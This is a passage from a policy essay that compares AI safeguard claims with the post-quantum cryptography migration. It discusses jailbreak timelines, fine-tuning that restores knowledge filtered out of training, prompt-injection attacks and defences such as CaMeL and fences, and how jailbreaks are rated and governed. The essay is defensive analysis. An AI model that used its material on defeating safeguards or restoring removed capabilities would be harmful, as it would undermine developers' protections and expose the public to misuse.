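Researchers estimate *z* partly from how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, an attacker's machine would need. That number has fallen sharply. A 2012 estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key was a billion qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019), which cites that estimate, reduced it to 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) reduced it to under a million with the same assumptions about hardware.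 In October 2026, researchers mostly from Alice & Bob, a French quantum computing company, estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) that about 23,000 qubits of a different kind would be enough.

| Year of estimate | Qubits needed | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 1,100 |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 |
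| 2025 | about 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 |
| 2026 (different hardware) | about 23,000 | 3.1 days | 0.07 |

The last column, which multiplies the machine's size by its running time, barely changed between 2019 and 2025, because Gidney's 2025 machine was about 20 times smaller but had to run about 15 times as long. The change is still bad for defenders, because engineers will probably be able to build the smaller machine first, and an attacker who wants a valuable key can wait five days.

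Suppose that the largest quantum computer doubles in size every two years, a rate invented for this example. A 20-fold cut in the number of qubits needed would save 4.3 doublings, or almost nine years. The hospital's *z* would fall from 12 years to little more than three, even if the hardware forecast stayed the same.

The newest estimates, from 2026, are much lower but need more caution because they change Gidney's assumptions about hardware. He saw no way to get another tenfold reduction without doing so. Pappalardo and colleagues assume qubits that can go about 100 years without one kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits went only an hour without that error, the machine would need about 45,000 of them. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take roughly 67,000 to 102,000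 qubits made from single atoms.

Elliptic-curve keys are shorter and take a smaller quantum computer to break. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, at Google and elsewhere, estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that fewer than 500,000 conventional qubits could break a common 256-bit key within minutes, nearly a 20-fold reduction from earlier estimates. They think this machine may be easier to build than designs with under 100,000 qubits, which need more complicated connections between qubits.

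Babbush and colleagues also kept the details of their attack secret, but they published a zero-knowledge proof that lets anyone check that they have a design of the stated size without seeing it. They argue that people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off migrating, so researchers should keep publishing resource estimates even when they withhold the method. AI companies could likewise publish how long a new attack on their safeguards took without describing the attack.

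### The deadlines have moved

The US government has brought forward its most important deadlines. An executive order of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) calls for agencies to move their most valuable and sensitive systems to post-quantum key establishment, the step in which computers agree on a secret key, by the end of 2030. Agencies have until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures. The order excludes national security systems, and Vought's memorandum gives agencies until 2035 to move the remaining civilian systems. NIST has since published guidance on which systems to move first, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026).

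Other governments are setting similar dates. *Post-quantum regulations converge on 2030* (Gayton, 2026) describes Australian, European and US rules that roughly agree on the year but differ in what they cover first. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) follows 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates.

Some companies want to move faster still. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* sets a target of 2029, citing progress in hardware, error correction and the estimates for factoring. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline* that Microsoft has also brought its schedule forward. The internet company Cloudflare notes that Google now prioritizes authentication over protecting harvested data, and infers that Google fears a code-breaking computer as early as 2030. If the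 computer is that close, an attacker who can forge logins may be a more urgent problem than one who can read old messages.

None of this shows that the machine will exist by 2030. Gidney didn't expect one by then but still supported NIST's original dates, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". His argument is persuasive when moving early mostly takes money and effort, and moving late would let attackers read ten years of secrets.

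### The inequality applied to AI models

Mosca's inequality is about encrypted data, so applying it to AI safeguards is only an illustration. Let *x* be how long a model's abilities stay dangerous, *y* how long the developer needs to replace a safeguard or cut off access, and *z* how long it takes attackers to find an easy way past the safeguard.

An open-weight model is the closest match to harvested data. An attacker can download it now, keep it, and remove its safeguards once a good enough tool appears. Suppose the model's abilities stay dangerous for 36 months and its safeguards hold for six. The attacker then has 30 months of dangerous use. The developer may invent a much better safeguard in month seven, but the developer can't install it on copies that other people already have.

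A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, gives attackers much less to harvest, because they can't save a refusal and later turn it into the answer. If attackers break the same safeguards in month six, and the developer notices at once but needs a month to respond, the attackers get one month of use. If the developer takes three months to notice, they get four. After the developer responds, the attackers can't get more harmful answers, but they keep the ones they received, which may stay useful for the rest of the 36 months.

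A safety claim for a hosted model has to hold only until the developer can react, but for an open-weight model it has to hold for as long as the model is dangerous. At present, safeguards alone can't support the open-weight claim, because FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, which makes *z* almost zero. The developer would have to show instead that the model lacks dangerous abilities, or that those abilities will soon stop being dangerous.

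How soon that happens depends on the ability. Finding a particular software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has repaired the software, perhaps within months, but knowing how to make a biological weapon could be dangerous for decades. A developer might therefore keep a model hosted while defenders prepare, then publish its parameters once less of *x* remains. This wouldn't help much if a competitor published an equally capable model in the meantime.

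In August 2025, AISI published a post on current methods and open problems in managing the risks of increasingly capable open-weight systems. Those problems have since become more urgent. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model may soon be available in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after release.

Theft can immediately turn a hosted model into something like an open-weight one. The thief can run the model without the developer's separate classifiers or account bans, and the developer can't cut off access. A claim that depends on a one-month response therefore also depends on nobody stealing the model. The developer has to guard the model for as long as it is dangerous, even after customers can no longer buy access.

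Cryptocurrencies have a similar problem with coins whose owners have lost their keys or died. Nobody can move these coins to a post-quantum system. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and vulnerable to a quantum computer. The options they discuss include destroying the coins or regulating who may recover them. Neither option has a good equivalent for a dangerous model with copies on thousands of private computers.

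### Where the comparison breaks down

The arrival of a quantum attacker should be fairly easy to recognise. Today's quantum computers can't break RSA keys of the sizes people use, but a sufficiently large one could break them all. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an easier problem as a milestone. Solving it would take about 6,700 of their qubits and 21 minutes, and would warn everyone that larger machines were coming. A government might hide its progress, but defenders know which capability to watch for.

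AI-assisted attackers already succeed some of the time and are improving gradually, so there is no single day when safeguards stop working. A developer using the inequality has to choose its own *z*, such as the day when its red team first needs less than five hours to find a universal jailbreak. Another developer could reasonably set the threshold at one hour or fifty.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because the estimated size of the quantum computer required has also fallen gradually. Governments moved their deadlines while that estimate was still falling and before the machine existed. AI developers could do the same as their safeguards become easier to evade.

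The lack of a successor is a bigger problem. Organisations leaving RSA can move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST has standardised after years of public attempts to break them, so *y* is the time needed to install them. An AI developer whose classifiers fail may first have to invent a better safeguard, and nobody can say how long that will take. If *y* could be anything, the inequality always implies starting immediately, so it doesn't help in choosing a date.

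Restricting access is the only replacement a developer can count on. If a developer is willing to shut down a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, *y* is a matter of hours, plus the time it takes to notice the problem. But legitimate users lose the model too, so the developer will be tempted to wait for a better classifier.

Deadlines for AI safeguards would also have to be much shorter. NIST took almost two years to turn its draft timetable into a final one. In that time, open-weight models could catch up with the best closed model of the day at least twice.

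### Dates are useful even when the forecast is wrong

Even if nobody can predict attackers' progress, a developer can limit the damage from a bad forecast by reviewing its safeguards on a fixed schedule. Suppose a developer tests its safeguards against the latest attack tools every three months and needs one month to respond. If a new public tool defeats the safeguards, attackers have at most about four months before the developer fixes the problem or restricts the model, whether the tool appears four months after release or fourteen. With yearly reviews, attackers could have 13 months. The developer can choose the interval without a forecast, by deciding how much exposure it could tolerate.

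The quantum migration is evidence that an inaccurate date can still be useful. In 2022 the US government set a target of 2035, and four years later it decided that its most sensitive systems had to move sooner. According to Vought's memorandum, agencies had by then used their inventories to identify old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. The 2035 target had led them to do part of the slow work, even though it was too late for the most sensitive systems.

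An expiry date on a safety claim also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must produce new evidence by that date or stop making the claim. Without a date, the developer can keep relying on last year's tests until somebody proves that the safeguards have failed, which is hard to do when attackers keep their best jailbreaks secret.

Deadlines can also do harm. In the discussion of NIST's draft, John Mattsson of Ericsson complained that the 2035 date would force companies to use the first implementations available, many of which had severe bugs. He expected most of industry to respond by running old and new algorithms together. An AI developer under pressure to meet a review date could likewise rush out a poorly tested classifier, and would be wise to keep the old one running until the new one has proved reliable.

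Even frequent reviews can miss an attack that relies on a private tool the testers don't have.

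## Can any safety claim hold however strong the attacker is?

A few claims can, but they are narrow. Cryptographers distinguish conditional security, which assumes that attackers have limited computing power, from unconditional security, which doesn't. RSA and AES are only conditionally secure, because someone with unlimited computing power could factor any number or try every key. An unconditional claim would still hold when a better attack tool appeared. AI developers can't make such a claim about misuse, but some of their claims depend less on attackers being weak than red-team results do.

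### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is the standard example of unconditional security. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. If the message is the PIN 4821 and the key is 7359, the sender adds the digits in each position and keeps the last digit of each sum, which gives 1170. The receiver subtracts the key in the same way to recover the PIN.

An attacker who intercepts 1170 can try all 10,000 keys, but this produces all 10,000 possible PINs, each from exactly one key. Because every key was equally likely, the intercepted digits make no PIN more likely than it was before:

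P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

More computing power doesn't help the attacker, because the intercepted text contains no information about which PIN is right. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949 and showed that any cipher this secure needs a key at least as long as the message. Two offices that exchange a gigabyte a day would therefore have to deliver 365 gigabytes of secret key securely every year. Almost everyone accepts conditional security instead, because an AES-128 key is only 16 bytes long.

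Even this proof assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. Anyone who copies the key can read the message. The pad also doesn't hide the message's length or prevent anyone from altering the message on the way.

### A model that can't do the harm

An inability argument is the claim that a model could not do the harm even without safeguards. If that is true, jailbreaks would not make that harm possible.

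In their 2024 paper on safety cases, Clymer and colleagues describe how to support such a claim. A red team works out how someone could cause harm with an unrestricted model. It then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. The developer fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of the tasks such as human demonstrations, and checks that it still fails them.

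Without fine-tuning, a model that can do a task may still fail it because it refuses or because the testers prompted it badly. Training the model on correct demonstrations should rule out both explanations. The developer also has to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities of this kind. Otherwise, the failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The test shows only that this model failed these tasks after this training. To conclude that the model can't do the harm, the developer has to assume that the red team thought of every important plan and that nobody will find a much better way to use the model. The second assumption can fail even if the developer never changes the model, because attackers may improve their prompts or fine-tuning, or build better scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and check its work).

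Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would complete the project in 0.6% of attempts. If better scaffolding raised the success rate on each step to 90%, the model would complete the project in 35% of attempts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers either argue that scaffolding will not improve enough to matter, or monitor its progress and reassess the model. The second option helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

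Developers also can't use this argument for the models that worry them most, such as the one behind Fable 5. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to need other arguments as models become more capable.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A generally capable model might remain incapable in one subject if its developer keeps it ignorant of that subject. Erasing knowledge after training has not worked well so far, so researchers have tried filtering it out of the training data instead.

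In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of documents in the main training phase. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. To measure the effect on dangerous knowledge, they used questions about relatively harmless biology as a stand-in.

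The researchers then tried to put the filtered-out knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps.

The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, so a determined attacker could do much more of it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount". They think finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle, since the makers of the stand-in dataset and its tests reported spending over $200,000. But the size of that obstacle depends on the attacker's money and expertise, so the claim is still conditional.

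Rathi and Radford (2026) later used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with a 30th of the computing power.

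The 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge. Larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many million tokens of medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

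| Model's parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the training needed to restore the knowledge by about 20, a gain of 4.3 bits on the cryptographers' scale. But an attacker could still undo the protection with only about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens the model originally trained on. These figures aren't comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they answered questions. An attacker might also need less text than either experiment used, since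 someone may find a more efficient way to retrain a model.

Filtering protects a hosted model better, because attackers can't retrain it unless the developer lets them. But attackers could still supply the missing information, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use it. Adding a second defence after training prevented this in their tests, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. They also note that someone who can look up the information may not need the model much.

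Filters also miss some material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short passages in documents otherwise in English. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. It would probably be hard to use against cyber misuse, because attacking software takes many of the same programming skills that customers want.

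### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in what an AI agent reads, needs a different kind of protection. A developer can assume that the model will sometimes obey those instructions and restrict what the model can do when that happens.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system of this kind. One model writes a plan from the user's request but never reads untrusted material directly. A second model reads the emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, labels each piece of data with its source, and checks a policy before every action.

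If a hidden instruction fools the second model, that model may return a false answer, but it can't add a step to the plan. This holds however persuasive the instruction is, because neither model has to recognise the attack. But the protection depends on an honest user, correct policies and software that tracks every label properly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could leak secrets, and noted that CaMeL has no general proof that it is secure.

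CaMeL also makes agents less useful. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on the benchmark's banking tasks. Many ordinary tasks depend on untrusted material. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number comes from the invoice, so a strict system must block the payment or ask the user to approve it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works on defences and found that most could not support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

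Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL with machine-checked proofs about how information can flow through it. Their agent was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proofs cover every program written in the system's language, so if the software matches the proofs, the two successful attacks must have involved something the proofs don't rule out, such as an action the policy allowed.

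Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analysed a simpler precaution called a fence. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted material, the software permanently removes every tool that a hidden instruction could use. For example, an agent that summarises emails might lose the ability to open web pages, so that even a completely deceived model couldn't send private data out that way. Dongol proved that an attacker then learns nothing from the hidden instruction that they couldn't have learned from an agent that ignored it.

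The theorem holds whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction, but it has other conditions:

- The agent must fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted.
- Each hidden instruction can trigger only one action.
- The times at which the model obeys can't depend on the secrets or on which actions the software has blocked.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

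Dongol also leaves out attacks that cause damage without leaking information, and agents that choose each action as they go. The fence can make the agent less useful too, since an agent that loses its email tool can't reply to the message it has just read. Dongol points out that software that blocked every action would pass the same security test, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

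A design may also lose its protection when someone adapts it to another kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that operate a computer through typed commands. It found no measurable reduction in successful attacks across five models, though this result applies only to the researchers' own adaptation.

None of these designs is meant to stop misuse by the user. CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, so if the user is the attacker, it may carry out a harmful plan.

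### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can give a much firmer guarantee about ordinary software. Someone states a property of a program mathematically and proves that it always holds, and a proof checker confirms every step. The proof covers every input its statement describes, not just the ones someone has tested. Readers don't have to trust the proof's author, human or AI, but they must trust the checker and make sure that the stated property is the one they need.

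Such proofs used to take years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases patched them before writing the proof.

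One result is that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V processors, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits the attacker's strength doesn't matter, because there is no input that causes such a crash for even a future AI system to find.

An attacker can still look for weaknesses the result doesn't cover. The result covers programs that do one thing at a time, so it may not apply to a product that runs several tasks at once. It also may not apply if the product accepts larger inputs or uses the library differently. Other kinds of mistake are still possible, such as showing a private file to the wrong person. Like any proof about compiled code, this one assumes the processor behaves like its mathematical description.

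These proofs are about the software that attackers target, not Claude's behaviour. Like other repairs to vulnerable software, they could still make a jailbreak less harmful, and software owners can benefit without forecasting attackers' strength.

### Why no proof covers harmful help

A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has one for "this model will not give harmful help". The same explanation of a software flaw can help one person fix it and another exploit it. Which happens depends on what the person intends and already knows, and the model can't reliably learn either from the request. O'Brien and colleagues write that attempts to draw precise boundaries usually leave grey areas that attackers can exploit. They avoided the problem in their experiments by using an existing set of questions.

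A developer could prove a more exact claim, but it would be much less useful. Simple software can guarantee that a system never produces any sentence on a fixed list, but the model could express the same idea in other words. Software can also guarantee that no answer reaches the user if a classifier scores it above 0.5. Attackers would then look for harmful answers with lower scores, and the developer would again have to rely on red teams. A system that refused every request would satisfy any definition of harmlessness, but nobody would use it.

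Even with a perfect definition, the model would be hard to reason about. Programmers build ordinary software from parts with known purposes, so a proof can cover one part at a time. Training a large model produces billions of numbers that nobody assigned a purpose. Researchers have proved some properties of much smaller networks, typically that tiny changes to an image can't change how the network labels it. That would not be enough for harmful requests, which people can reword completely while still asking for the same thing.

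### Choosing who can use the model

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic limited Mythos to organisations such as the US government, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

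No jailbreak can put an attacker on the approved list, but the access system checks only credentials, such as passwords or security keys. It can't guarantee that the person using them is approved or honest, so a strong attacker may steal an account or recruit an employee who has one.

This risk grows with the number of users. If each account has an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing at least one that year is about 10% with 100 accounts and over 99% with 5,000, which could mean 50 people at each of 100 organisations. The thief might also face fewer safeguards than the public does, since Anthropic lifted some for Mythos 5's approved users. AI tools that help attackers break into computers could make such thefts more common, so the safety of vetted access still depends partly on how strong attackers are.

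The developer therefore has to keep monitoring approved users and limit what each account can do. For example, an organisation that needs the model to check its own software may not need it to examine anyone else's. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues also suggest filtering dangerous knowledge out of the model and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. Someone who stole only the model would not get the database. The developer could cut off a stolen account, but the thief would keep anything already copied.

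## When should a safety claim be withdrawn, and who decides?

A safety claim that depends on how strong attackers are will probably become false one day, and someone has to notice and withdraw it. NIST does this for cryptography in US government systems. It first discourages an algorithm and later forbids it, on dates it announces years ahead. An AI developer usually judges its own claim, even though withdrawing it could mean taking a profitable model off the market.

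### What should trigger a review

A new universal jailbreak is the most obvious reason to review a claim, because it shows that someone has already got past the safeguards. But criminals won't report the ones they find, so the review may start months late. The rule also needs a severity threshold, because if any jailbreak voided a claim, no developer could make a safety claim. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

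The release of a stronger public model can give an earlier warning, which the developer can't miss or hide. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting when such a model is released. Many of these retests will find nothing wrong, since a more capable model isn't always a better attacker.

The most direct reason to review a safety claim is a fall in the cost of an attack. Suppose that cost halves every four months. A developer that starts a review when the cheapest known attack still costs twice the claimed minimum then has four months to strengthen the safeguards before the claim becomes false. In the meantime, it could close the model to new customers, much as NIST discourages the use of an algorithm before forbidding it. The developer also needs a rule for acting immediately in case a new kind of attack suddenly makes the cost plummet.

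Of these triggers, only a review date still works when the developer has stopped looking for problems. A developer could easily adopt all of them and review the claim when the first one occurs.

Withdrawing a model should require much stronger evidence than reviewing one, because an unnecessary withdrawal cuts off every legitimate user, which does more harm than wasting some testing on an unnecessary review.

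### Anthropic's severity scale

The draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
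- **Breadth** is the number of distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the initial level. Raters may then raise it, for example because no fix will be available soon or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

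Because of that rule, the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a serious finding in December 2021, would rate CJS-0 today even though the model's behavior would be the same.

Progress in AI can raise or lower a rating. A technique that takes specialists months to find scores zero for discoverability. If a new AI tool could find it in an afternoon, that score would rise, and so might the score for ease of weaponization. But if the same progress gave open-weight models the same hacking skills as the developer's model, the capability gain would fall to zero, and so would the whole rating. The developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards had become much easier to break, but that breaking them mattered less.

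This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It also gives developers a reason to relax some safeguards as other tools improve. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many other models can also find, so that defenders can repair them.

A low rating doesn't mean the public is safe, because the scale measures only what one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Suppose two companies have models that can find the same dangerous flaws, and both models are easy to jailbreak. Each company could point to the other's model and argue that its jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. Neither would have to act, even though attackers would lose the ability if both did. The company with the weakest safeguards would in effect set the standard for the rest. One remedy is to compare each jailbreak with the tools attackers would still have if every developer fixed the known weaknesses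 in its safeguards.

Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These promises commit Anthropic to repairing the safeguards quickly, but not to taking the model offline if the repair fails.

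### Who should do the rating?

Resilient Cyber welcomes a common scale but doubts that one score can guide decisions. Anthropic modelled its draft scale for jailbreaks on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US agencies used those scores to decide how quickly to repair flaws, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected computer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that policy with a method that considers such circumstances. Jailbreak ratings could have the same problem, because a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers.

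The newsletter also questions whether people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It favours an independent owner such as OWASP, a software-security organisation already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author is a founding member of that project and admits he is biased, but the companies' conflict of interest is real. Anthropic may well have been right that the Fable 5 jailbreaks were minor, but that judgement would have been more convincing from a neutral rater.

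CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would give the job of assessing jailbreaks to the government. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models. They would rate each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people could obtain it, and whether it works only for single questions or also for long agent tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for that last distinction.

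The government would then choose a response to match, which could be asking for a repair, requiring identity checks or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. Unlike Anthropic's posts, the proposal makes withdrawal one of the planned responses to a jailbreak. CNAS accepts that officials would still have to decide, but they would at least start from a test run by someone other than the developer.

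### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to a duty to plan for future attackers. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for people getting around the safeguards and for the model becoming more capable after the assessment.

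Signatories also agree to state the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think something has seriously undermined it, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If they conclude that a risk is no longer acceptable, they must reduce it, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. These duties cover most of the triggers a good claim needs. But the code requires only that the margin be appropriate, so the developer is the first to judge how large it should be.

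American rules rely more on cooperation. According to Anthropic, an executive order of 2 June 2026 established a clearinghouse where agencies deal with cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The company has promised to take part, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response.

In September the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal monitoring, external reviews and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

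FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is also voluntary but more specific. Version 1.0 lists popular jailbreak techniques that a model should withstand, including ways of combining them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that failing means people can break the model with techniques other developers already defend against, but passing doesn't certify the model as secure. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard over time and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

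If a model failed to resist an attack with a known defence, that would be a strong reason to withdraw the safety claim, because the developer couldn't argue that no defence existed. A standard based on known defences is much less useful against new attacks, because a model could meet it on the same day that somebody invented an attack nobody knew how to stop.

### A pause that no rule required

Developers still make most of these decisions themselves. In its 2025 report on the safeguards for an earlier model, Anthropic says it will continually monitor whether the report's key points still hold. When it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, Anthropic consulted outside experts but made the decision itself.

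Anthropic's own rules give it a lot of freedom. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company's policy for handling dangerous models contains no test that a model must pass before release. He also says that the company took back an earlier commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. He quotes Anthropic's argument that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on.

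Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay published on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" more capable models require. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted that delay.

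The pause on releases is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue because its safeguards are too weak. It is weaker evidence that self-regulation works, because Anthropic alone will decide when the classifiers are good enough. Amodei's statement about them gives no figure for the required standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell.

The pause also applies only to new models. Anthropic reasons that a more capable model needs better classifiers, which is sensible, but older models also need better ones as attackers improve. A company that holds back its next model should also retest the ones it is already selling.

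### Who may block a model?

On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on an essay in which Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Two days later, a government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that accompanied the essay, had also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

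In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and it would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

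Anthropic's draft AI bill made safety advocates furious. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

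Hashim also compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require independent evaluators to assess AI companies, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger federal rule would need a new act of Congress. This may be the draft's worst feature, given how quickly attackers' tools improve.

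The requirement of imminent risk suits a visible emergency better than a failing safeguard. In the invented example based on Clymer and colleagues' model, better attack tools raised the expected number of successful attacks eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.4 a year. The chance of a success in any given month would still be only about 3%, which a government lawyer would struggle to call imminent. Each success did $100 million of damage, also well below the bill's threshold. By the time officials could point to a particular attack in preparation, the attackers might already have all the answers they needed.

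The bill would also reverse the burden of proof. A safety case requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable, whereas the bill would require the government to show that it isn't, even though the developer has most of the evidence.

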